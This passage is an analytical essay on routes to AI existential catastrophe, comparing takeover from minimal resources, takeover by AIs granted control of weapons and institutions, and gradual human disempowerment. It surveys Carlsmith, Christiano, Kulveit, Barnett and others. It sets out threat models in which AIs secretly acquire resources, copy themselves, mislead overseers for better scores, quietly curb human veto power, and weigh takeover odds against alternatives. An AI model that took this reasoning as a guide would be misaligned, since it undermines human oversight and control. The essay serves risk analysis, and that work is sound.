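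A hundred thousand AI workers could not defeat the world by themselves, and people could still switch off the AIs everywhere else. Karnofsky replies that switching them off would leave people without the use of their own servers and robots, while the AIs' headquarters kept growing. The headquarters might also have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

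This answers the objection only if the AIs can set up the headquarters before anyone notices. To do that, AIs with jobs but no property would have to acquire resources secretly, much like the AI on the rented server, though with far more help. AIs that already controlled a country's weapons could skip most of this. The switch-off objection is therefore strong while AIs mainly do office work, and weakens as people give them control of weapons and factories.

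### How much power AIs have now

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, 88 percent of organizations already use AI. Inside AI companies, agents work on the companies' own software and have enough access to start the small unauthorized deployments that METR thought plausible. Governments are buying AI too. In mid-2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

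Karnofsky's scenario requires much more than AI adoption. An organization can use AI without letting it spend money, hire people or operate machines, and a defense contract doesn't put a model in command of troops. The AIs in his scenario could do most of these things, in enough places that people could not easily take back control. Adoption figures are a poor guide to how close we are to that scenario. A company that stops requiring staff to approve its AI's payments has given the AI real power, but the figures don't change because the company already counted as an adopter.

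## Gradual loss of control without a takeover attempt

Karnofsky's scenario still ends in a revolt, because at some point the AIs have to turn on people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI ever does this. In *Position*, the version they wrote for a machine-learning conference, they expect people to lose influence mainly because machines will be more competitive in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Their argument makes six claims:

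1. Economies, governments and cultures shape our future, and at the moment they give people roughly what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on track in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
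4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AIs may collect those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich company can buy political influence, for example, and use it to get richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

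Most of the argument depends on the second claim. It is easy to overlook how much influence people have just by being needed, because no society has ever managed without them.

### How being needed gives people influence

Employers pay wages because they need workers, and companies make what people want because workers spend those wages. If AIs do most of the work, more of the spending comes from companies buying chips and electricity from one another. This can matter even if people don't get poorer. Suppose 60 percent of an economy's output goes to people, and that this part grows by 2 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 percent. After thirty years people have about 80 percent more, but their share of output has fallen to about 6 percent.

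The drift could begin before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models in practice, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in these teams mostly defer to the AI, their work may stop reflecting human values. The teams could still outcompete others because they are faster or more capable.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Customs that left people unable to work or feed themselves would not last long, so the cultures that survived mostly kept people alive and productive. Tom Davidson disagrees with much of Kulveit's paper but accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Once AI has made human labor obsolete, a culture could be terrible for people and still spread.

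Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. On this view, democracy spread partly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them more freedom did better than those that didn't. A made-up example shows how a government could stop needing its citizens.

A hypothetical democracy gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing workers and 20 percent from taxing company profits. If everyone went on strike for a month, the government would lose almost 7 percent of its yearly revenue, and the trains and hospitals would stop as well. Over the next twenty years, AI firms take over most of the work. Revenue doubles, but only 10 percent of it now comes from workers, while three AI firms pay 20 percent each. A month-long strike would now cost less than 1 percent of yearly revenue, but the government would lose a fifth of its revenue if one of the three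 firms moved abroad.

The budget changes next. The government used to spend $10,000 on training a young worker and get back $15,000 in extra taxes over that worker's life. Now the worker may never find a job, so training only costs money, while a new power station for the AI firms increases revenue. Voters still want schools and the government still funds them, but every year the finance ministry has a reason to cut that funding.

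To save money, the government then automates the tax office, the courts and much of the police. Carrying out an unpopular order used to take thousands of people, some of whom could refuse. Elections continue and no AI ever breaks a law or disobeys anyone, but candidates rely on the AI firms for money and on AIs for policy advice. When a new government tries to raise taxes on the firms, it finds that they could move to a country with lower taxes.

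Oil-rich countries are the closest real comparison, since their governments can also fund themselves without taxing many workers. Some of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and still is. So a government doesn't automatically abandon its citizens when it stops depending on their taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries, hospitals and army, while the government in the example does not.

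### Wrong targets and many small harms

Christiano described a related decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), which has a slow half and a sudden half. The slow half is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder to learn by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime.

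AI will be very good at pursuing measurable goals. Christiano expects companies to increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces to reduce complaints by hiding their failures. For a while, people notice these problems and fix them. But as society gets more complicated, they need AI to fix them too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

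In the sudden half, AIs seek influence for themselves. Training might favor such AIs because behaving well helps them gain influence. They would cooperate until a moment, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack, when people could not recover from many automated systems failing together. Then they would stop cooperating. This is close to the coordinated revolt of deployed AIs that Karnofsky describes, so only the slow half is a case of losing control without a takeover attempt.

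The slow half of Christiano's scenario can lead to the sudden half, because a society that has automated its police and army is easier to overthrow. In a quieter version of the sudden half, military leaders give an order and find that the automated army does not carry it out. Christiano also doubts that there is a clear line between an AI whose measurable goal has diverged from what people wanted and an AI that was never pursuing that goal.

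The slow half of Christiano's account assumes that developers have failed to make AIs that try to do what people intend, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI did what its designers intended. In the made-up democracy, for example, the AIs that ran the tax office collected the right taxes.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a third route, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper distinguishes this from decisive risk, in which extremely capable AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. No single AI has to be behind the accumulating harms, and people usually discuss many of them as ethical or social problems.

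Her "perfect storm" example takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust anyone enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

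Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in Kulveit's it could be rich, peaceful and efficient, but people would no longer be in charge of it. Kasirzadeh's scenario also relies on people using AI to do harm, such as the criminals who attack the grids. Neither scenario requires an AI to try to take over.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Her argument shows how AI could cause a global disaster better than it shows that the disaster would be existential, because it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Economies recovered from the pandemic, and the RAND researchers who studied extinction thought that people might rebuild even after a nuclear war.

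### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, one or more AIs operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report says this would require AIs that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. In the passive kind, people lose control because they rely too much on AI for decisions and other important functions. Kulveit's scenario and the slow half of Christiano's are both passive.

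Official discussions focus on active loss of control. The report's chapter on loss of control mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition fits the break-in at Hugging Face, which the panel was studying, but it would not cover a country whose AIs all obey their instructions while its citizens' votes matter less every year.

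Passive loss of control requires AI that is good enough and cheap enough to replace people in most important roles, and people who keep choosing to use it. It doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, an AI that escapes from its developer, or a deceptive AI that hides its goals and waits for a chance to seize power. In Christiano's version, AIs do mislead people, but they do so because it improves their scores, which requires no secret plan.

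The word "gradual" may also be misleading. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to the phrase "slow takeoff", since the process is gradual only relative to the usual stories of sudden takeover. If AI improves very fast, companies and governments might hand over most of their decisions within a few years.

Some evidence suggests that individuals rely on AI in harmful ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which doctors' ability to find tumors without AI had dropped by 6 percent three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But a doctor who has lost some skill can still vote, strike or complain, so these studies are weak evidence about how much power people have collectively. The report calls the idea that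 individual effects could add up until society crosses a threshold "highly speculative", and says that nobody yet has methods for measuring it.

### Would aligned AIs protect people's influence?

If AIs did what their owners wanted, people could ask them for honest advice. An AI could tell a shareholder that her company no longer served her, or tell a voter which candidates depended on AI firms. It could also predict a gradual loss of control early and suggest laws to prevent it. This would largely prevent the slow half of Christiano's story, in which people lose track of what is happening because they can't trust what their systems tell them.

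Good AI advice would help less where people understand the danger but would lose out by acting on it alone. A company that heeds its AI's warning against automating its board may lose customers to a rival that has automated its own. Countries face the same pressure, and Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. If two countries start out equal and one grows three percentage points faster each year, its economy is about 80 percent larger after twenty years. The slower country would have to either secure a treaty or tolerate falling behind. A reader commenting on Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), points out that people sometimes think ahead and act against their immediate incentives. Good AI advisers might help them reach agreements, but those agreements would have to cover many competing companies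 and countries.

If AIs run most of a government, the outcome also depends on what they are aligned to. If they are loyal to the state as an institution, the officials above them may end up approving whatever the AIs recommend, leaving no person with much real power. If they are loyal to the president, the president can become a dictator, though citizens and other officials would probably resist. AIs loyal to a constitution that lets voters replace the government would protect people better, but someone would have to decide what that loyalty meant in practice and keep checking that the AIs still had it.

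Even an AI that correctly understood human welfare might not care much about human control. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), people's power to overrule an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, because people might block a plan that serves that goal. An AI that wants people to be healthy and happy loses little by its own standards if it quietly limits their power to say no. The paper compares the result to Alexis de Tocqueville's description of a mild, caring government that keeps its citizens "in perpetual childhood."

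This is a good reason to distinguish an AI that wants people to do well from one that wants them to stay in charge. Developers could try to train the second kind, which would count the loss of human control as a serious harm. The problem in *The Veto Variable* therefore comes from choosing the wrong goal, and it doesn't affect every AI that people might call aligned.

### Could voters and owners reverse course?

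Davidson thinks people would keep much more economic power than Kulveit suggests. Even if AIs earned high wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give people the money. If AIs earned 95 percent of all income and people earned 5 percent, a 50 percent tax on AIs would leave people with 52.5 percent of the total. People could then decide what most companies made, and they would control the demand for culture even if AIs produced nearly all of it. Davidson admits that AI might exploit people's psychological weaknesses, as TikTok already does, but expects its victims to visibly do badly and lose status and influence, which would counteract the trend.

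Kulveit's follow-up essay compares replies like this to a shell game, in which a trickster moves a ball between cups. If people worry about the economy, the reply is that the government will tax AI and share the money. If they ask what will keep the government on people's side, the reply is culture and democracy, and if they then ask about culture, the reply is that people will still have the money. Each reply relies on an institution that the same process is weakening.

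Under Davidson's tax, people would get 47.5 of their 52.5 percent, or about nine-tenths of their income, from the government. They would be rich as long as the government kept paying, but a government that no longer needed them could stop. Still, the shell-game reply doesn't prove that every institution must fail. If people kept firm control of just one, such as the legislature, they could use it to repair the others. Whether they could do so in time depends largely on Kulveit's fifth claim, that losses in one system spread to the rest faster than people can use the systems they still control to stop them.

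Voters who still controlled their legislature could use it in several ways. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, suggests that they could ban AI from critical sectors, license AI-run companies according to their record, or require developers to train their models differently. It also expects human owners to object if an AI uses a company's assets for its own purposes. Owners would have much less reason to object to an AI that made them money while weakening everyone else's position.

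The most thorough criticism of gradual scenarios comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe a society that moves toward disaster with little resistance. In their scenarios, feedback only increases the danger, but in history it has also reduced it, because people who feel threatened by a technology organize against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than textile workers did.

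Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He expects countries to follow different paths, some of which could reverse or lead to major conflict.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out a lot of likely resistance, but his examples suggest that resistance has to come early. Factories kept their machines despite the attacks on them, and he concedes that the direct effects of those revolts were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts that only people could write well enough. Once AIs can do the work, a strike costs an employer very little, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolution difficult too. Because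 countries differ, people would still have influence in some places, but those places would have to withstand competition from the rest.

Christiano made a stronger claim in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagines people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and argues that they could not later take it back. People would have no other way to do the work, the AIs could stop them, and almost no one doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would want the change. Only the first reason applies if the AIs remain obedient. Obedient AIs would help people take the work back if told to, though the losses might be enormous.

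People might also not realize that they need to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too small to notice until they have already given up their authority. Researchers don't yet have a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI, so they can't say how far it has gone or when it would become irreversible. The paper suggests tracking human control for years, once someone has worked out what to measure.

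### Would the loss be permanent?

A decline in human influence is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over where civilization is going and every realistic way to get it back. The paper rates influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). A low score today doesn't show that the loss is permanent. For example, people under a dictatorship may have almost no influence for decades and then overthrow the dictator.

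The six claims explain why people could lose influence better than they explain why the loss would be permanent. A society can drift in a bad direction for a long time and still recover. The best case for permanence is that people have usually regained power because others needed their work, military service or taxes. Workers have refused to work, soldiers have refused to shoot, and governments have needed taxpayers badly enough to make concessions. People could no longer regain power in these ways if AI removed the need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

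Davidson expects a different bad outcome: a small group of people ends up with most of the economic power. He thinks the pressures Kulveit describes push strongly toward this, but not toward all humans losing power. A permanent oligarchy could still destroy most of humanity's potential, depending on what its rulers did. But most people would be losing control to other people, who would be using AI as a tool.

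Some people also question whether losing relative power has to be bad. The industrial revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people now regard that as a tragedy, even for the aristocrats' descendants. Perhaps humans could likewise become a less important but comfortable part of a richer civilization. But the aristocrats' descendants could work and vote in countries that needed workers and voters, so they did not depend on the goodwill of the people who replaced them. Humans without useful work would depend on such goodwill indefinitely, while AI industries competed with them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this competition could eventually lead to human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

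How soon the loss of control could become permanent depends partly on when robots can do the physical work that AIs still need people for. Until then, workers could shut down power stations and mines, even after AIs had taken over office work. Workers would lose that option once AIs became self-sufficient, which Cotra expects decades sooner than Lee does.

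## Whether the case for existential risk needs this premise

The disputed claim is that existential risk from AI is serious only if an AI could take over the world from minimal resources. The threshold for a serious risk is a matter of judgment, but a 1 percent chance of catastrophe this century seems reasonable, since few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

One credible route to catastrophe that doesn't require takeover from minimal resources is enough to refute the claim that existential risk depends on it. Even if every AI that escaped ran out of money or got caught, people might still put misaligned AIs in charge of weapons, power stations and government offices, giving them the power that the escaped AIs failed to get. Humans could also lose control gradually, without any AI seeking power. Defending the claim would require showing that these two routes together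 have less than a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The usual objections, such as that rival AIs would check one another or that workers and voters would resist, aren't strong enough to justify that much confidence.

The claim is therefore false, though most of the risk might still come from an AI taking over the world starting with minimal resources.

The ability to take over also would not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because an AI would have to try to do it. How many AIs would have to try depends on the route to takeover. Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of building an AI that would try. If a takeover needs all five AIs, the chance that all of them would try is about one in 3,000. If any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. So if takeover from minimal resources were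 easy, everyone's safety would depend on no developer building an AI that would try.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI into six premises about the years up to 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Does the AI's starting point matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AIs that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | No |
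| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AIs that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | A little, because the premise concerns AIs that people would want to deploy |
| 4. Some deployed AIs seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes, because people have already put these AIs to work |
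| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Yes, because an AI that starts with more has less to acquire |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new numbers for the separate premises. He calls the original figures unstable. When he put in low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 to 4 percent from the same argument, and was mainly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

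The first premise is mostly about how fast AI improves. Someone who is now certain of that premise, and keeps the other numbers the same, gets an existential risk estimate of 7.9 percent.

None of the premises mentions an AI that starts with almost nothing. The fourth is about deployed AIs. Carlsmith allows that people might deploy some by accident, but he thinks the main danger is that more and more people will choose to. He compares the AIs to chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections, but willing to seize power if they got the chance. People might contain the chimpanzees at first. But during a pandemic the pressure to use them would be strong, and anyone who refused would lose elections and fall behind business and military rivals.

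A deployed AI may have little power, though. One that answers customers' emails has hardly more to work with than one on a rented server. The fifth premise has to cover every step from there to control of the world. Carlsmith thinks some attempts would be easy to stop, such as when a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An AI that had already copied itself to an unknown number of computers would be much harder to get rid of.

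Someone who thinks takeover from minimal resources is impossible should therefore lower the fifth number, and perhaps the fourth. Lowering the fifth from 40 to 30 percent brings the total down to 3.9 percent. If only the fifth number changed, it would have to fall below 8 percent to bring the total below 1 percent. AIs that had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power would then have less than a one in twelve chance of going on to disempower humanity. That estimate seems too confident if the AIs were already running a large part of the economy.

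Carlsmith thinks existential risk doesn't require a special kind of take-off, and suspects that some people assume it does because earlier writing emphasized one. The assumption that an AI must be able to take over from minimal resources may have a similar origin. The most vivid story is of a lone AI, and it usually needs a sudden jump in ability to be plausible, so people can easily assume that any catastrophe would have to happen that way.

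### What an easy win would settle

Without this premise, it is harder to explain why an AI would try to take over. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AIs that could take over very easily and in many ways.

An AI will try to take over only if it makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers takeover as an option. It must also have goals that concern what happens in the world over a long enough period. An AI whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. The AI must also judge the attempt to be better than its best alternative.

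Carlsmith's framework for this last comparison can be written as a sum. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success, *S* the value it places on having taken over, *I* its dislike of what it would have to do on the way (its inhibitions), *F* the value it places on trying and failing, and *N* the value of its best alternative. It tries if

*p*(*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

Suppose the best alternative is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth nothing, because people would shut it down. The chance of success it needs is then as follows:

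| Value of a successful takeover | Chance needed with no inhibitions | Chance needed if inhibitions cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99% | Never worth trying |
| 110 | 91% | Never worth trying |
| 200 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% |

If an AI is almost certain to win, the risk of failure gives it little reason not to try. If it also has many ways to win, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI trained never to lie might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. If both conditions hold, even the AI in the top row would try, although it barely prefers ruling the world to its ordinary work. To predict a takeover, we would only need to know that power is slightly useful for the AI's goals, as it is for a great many goals.

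*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* illustrates this with an example from Bostrom. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The example is silly, but it makes some sense if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. If the attempt had even a 1 percent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the AI would do better not to try.

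Whether an AI would want to take over also depends on what it would win. Someone might gladly accept rule over a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI may also care about several things at once. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the week with family and also to make one paperclip. That person would stay home rather than spend a month hacking and building to make the paperclip a little more secure.

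If an AI can't easily take over, forecasting a takeover requires evidence about what that particular AI wants, what it dislikes doing and what else it could do. Developers can influence all of these. Carlsmith thinks even fairly crude training against lying or hurting people might be enough to stop an AI that has only a few ways to take over.

But an easy takeover doesn't have to start from minimal resources. Carlsmith points out that the same simple argument works for a group of AIs that could easily take over together. If people put AIs in charge of most weapons and factories, they might make takeover easy for AIs that could never have managed it from a rented server. For a group, the argument also requires that the AIs cooperate, or rebel separately at about the same time, but it doesn't require detailed claims about their motives. Without an easy takeover, the case for risk loses its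 simplest explanation of motive, but rejecting the minimal-resources premise rules out only one way for takeover to be easy.

An AI might also gamble on a takeover that would probably fail. One reader of the essay expects misaligned AIs to place almost no value on the alternatives people offer them, because their goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. *N* would then be close to *F*, and an AI without inhibitions would try even if its chance of success were tiny. An AI that expected its developer to retrain or delete it anyway could be in this position. This is a good reason not to rely on fear of failure alone to deter an AI. But the argument assumes that people can't find anything the AI wants, which the next objection disputes.

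### Trading instead of taking over

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would often do better to work within the law. It could ask for the right to sell its own labor and use the money to buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips" or whatever else it wanted. War uses up resources, and the AI might lose. A plot could leak before it began, and other AIs would have their own reasons to fight back. Barnett thinks a war for control of the world would probably have people and AIs on both sides.

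This argument is about what an AI would gain or lose by taking over, so it doesn't depend on AIs being weak. Barnett says that even an easy takeover can be a bad choice for an AI if it could get nearly as much through trade. He also thinks the usual argument would wrongly imply that people violently disempower those whose values differ from theirs. Hardly anyone shares all of Barnett's values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

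How good a trade must be to deter a takeover depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose an AI could get 10 percent of the world's resources by trading, all of them by taking over, and nothing if a takeover failed. If it values every extra unit of resources equally, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its resources, the chance has to be above 32 percent. Either AI would attempt a takeover if it were almost certain to win. Barnett's argument is therefore strong when a takeover would be risky, but much weaker when the AI could win easily, unless trade would get it nearly everything it wants.

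Erich Grunewald replied that the same reasoning would have predicted the survival of the Neanderthals. Our ancestors suffered losses when they fought the Neanderthals, who had every reason to fight back, and the two groups could have traded peacefully. No single human was in charge, and humans often fought one another. The Neanderthals still died out, largely because of what humans did. Barnett accepts that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition with a more intelligent one, but denies that this happens by default whenever the two have different values.

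That distinction matters a lot for forecasts of near-certain doom but less here, because the probability of catastrophe could easily exceed the 1 percent threshold even if it happened only in some cases.

Other replies consider what peaceful AIs might do. Owen Cotton-Barratt worries that AIs that gained power lawfully might decide that people use too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights and numbers by legitimate means, until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Another commenter imagines AIs spreading an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to support the robot economy.

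Barnett thinks a peaceful takeover would be much better than a violent one, and not very bad in itself. He imagines robots made of silicon that are otherwise identical to people in every way that matters, including their ability to feel happiness and pain. If these robots lawfully earned most of the world's wealth, he sees no more reason to object than if other people had earned it. Cotton-Barratt agrees that such robots should be free to get rich, but says their creators have a special responsibility. If an oracle told us that a nursery full of babies would one day be extremely influential, we would take more care than usual over how they grew up.

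If Barnett is right, violent takeover is less likely from any starting point, but gradual loss of control may be more likely. AIs that can earn and save lawfully may end up with most of the wealth, and people would then depend on what the AIs chose to do with it. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether the AIs have lives worth valuing. Nobody knows whether they will, though Barnett expects so.

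His argument also depends on AIs having something to gain by behaving well. At the moment they aren't entitled to pursue goals of their own, so a misaligned AI can't take a job and keep the wages. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to change this by offering a scheming model money or computing power if it does its job in good faith, or at least turns itself in. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks such a model might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover. These deals would help most with AIs that were unlikely to succeed in a takeover, and those AIs would also have to trust people to honor them.

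### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

Thorstad objects that even if power would help an AI, the AI may not want enough power to disempower humanity. A common answer is that AIs will be misaligned, so they won't care what happens to us. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not a threat to humanity. The argument works only if AIs care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs the harm.

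The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad put this case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused to consider the plan because it would cause needless suffering. Older systems took instructions literally because their designers had to reduce each goal to a simple score. Thorstad argues that language models have learned enough about human morality to avoid such mistakes. The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests was also a very simple program, and training on a wider range of situations should leave less room for such errors.

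Thorstad is right that no known case of misalignment comes close to what the argument requires. But a model's answers about a hypothetical case are weak evidence of how it would act. Mythos 5, for example, often attacked in situations where its own answers, when asked, indicated that attacking would harm real people. Those attacks were still far less serious than disempowering humanity. No AI has yet had a realistic chance to do that, so we don't know how today's models would behave if they had one.

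Thorstad's doubts about counting reward functions apply here too. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. This is a good reply to arguments that only count possible goals, but it doesn't settle how reliably training gives AIs good goals.

Carlsmith now accepts part of this criticism and says that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He intends his framework to help explain when an AI that has some reason to seek power has enough reason to act on it.

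Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of AIs would pursue catastrophic amounts of power. This objection is weaker if one AI could take over from a rented server, because a single unusual AI would then be enough. Takeover from a granted position normally needs many AIs to want power at about the same time, so the objection is stronger there, unless most of those AIs are copies of a few models with the same flaw. The objection doesn't apply to gradual loss of control.

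### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from an argument with only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people could ban the research. Powerful AIs could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any whose goals do.

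If each of these had a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time. If each chance were 80 percent, that figure would rise to about 41 percent.

The two premises leave open how an AI gets its power, so the argument doesn't require the AI to start with minimal resources. But each way humanity could survive works better against some routes to power than others.

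| What saves humanity | Takeover from minimal resources | Takeover from a granted position | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | Works well, because a lone AI needs extraordinary ability | Works less well, because huge numbers of ordinary AIs might be enough | Works only if AI stays too weak or expensive to replace most people |
| A ban on research | Has to hold everywhere, since one project could be enough | Has to come before people depend on AI | Has to come before people depend on AI |
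| AIs with safe goals | Every highly capable AI needs them | Most AIs in powerful positions need them | Doesn't work alone, because obedient AIs can still replace people |
| Detection and shutdown | Has to work before the AI spreads | Gets harder as AIs take over essential work | Does little, because no AI has to misbehave |

Someone who thinks scientific barriers would stop a lone AI from taking over could still reasonably worry about the scenarios in the other two columns. They might think that AI will never invent a decisive weapon on its own, but will become good enough to run offices and armies. Someone who expects takeover attempts to be caught could dismiss both kinds of takeover, but would need a different argument against gradual loss of control.

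### How much of the risk depends on it

A premise can be unnecessary to an argument and still account for most of one person's worry. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each give a probability to all three routes. If the routes are independent, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover from minimal resources | 2% | 8% |
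| Takeover from a granted position | 5% | 0.5% |
| Gradual loss of control | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **11.6%** | **8.9%** |
| **Total without takeover from minimal resources** | **9.8%** | **1.0%** |

These numbers are invented. If both people became convinced that takeover from minimal resources was impossible, Ana would have almost as much reason to worry as before, while Ben's estimate would fall by almost nine-tenths, to the 1 percent threshold. The disputed claim therefore roughly describes Ben's view of the risk, but Ben would be wrong to think it must also hold for Ana.

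Someone who, like Byrnes, expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly on a small amount of hardware will probably divide the risk as Ben does. Someone who expects gradual progress and wide use of AI will probably divide it more as Ana does. Two people can therefore agree on the total risk but react in opposite ways to the same evidence about escaped AIs.

Published estimates seldom divide the risk by the resources an AI starts with. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* comes closest. It estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 6 percent from losing control of an AGI system and about 12 percent from all AGI-related causes. The difference includes cases where AI makes other existential risks worse. The loss-of-control figure doesn't separate an AI on a rented server from AIs in command of an army, so we can't use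 it to judge whether Ana or Ben is closer to the truth. But on these numbers, about half the risk would remain even if no AI ever escaped human control.

The three routes are probably not independent. If they overlap completely, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only in worlds where the most likely one would too, the total risk equals the largest of the three probabilities. If they never overlap, it equals their sum. Ana's total is therefore between 5 and 12 percent, and Ben's between 8 and 9 percent. Without takeover from minimal resources, Ana's would be between 5 and 10 percent and Ben's between 0.5 and 1 percent. However much the routes overlap, then, removing that one lowers Ben's total far more than Ana's.

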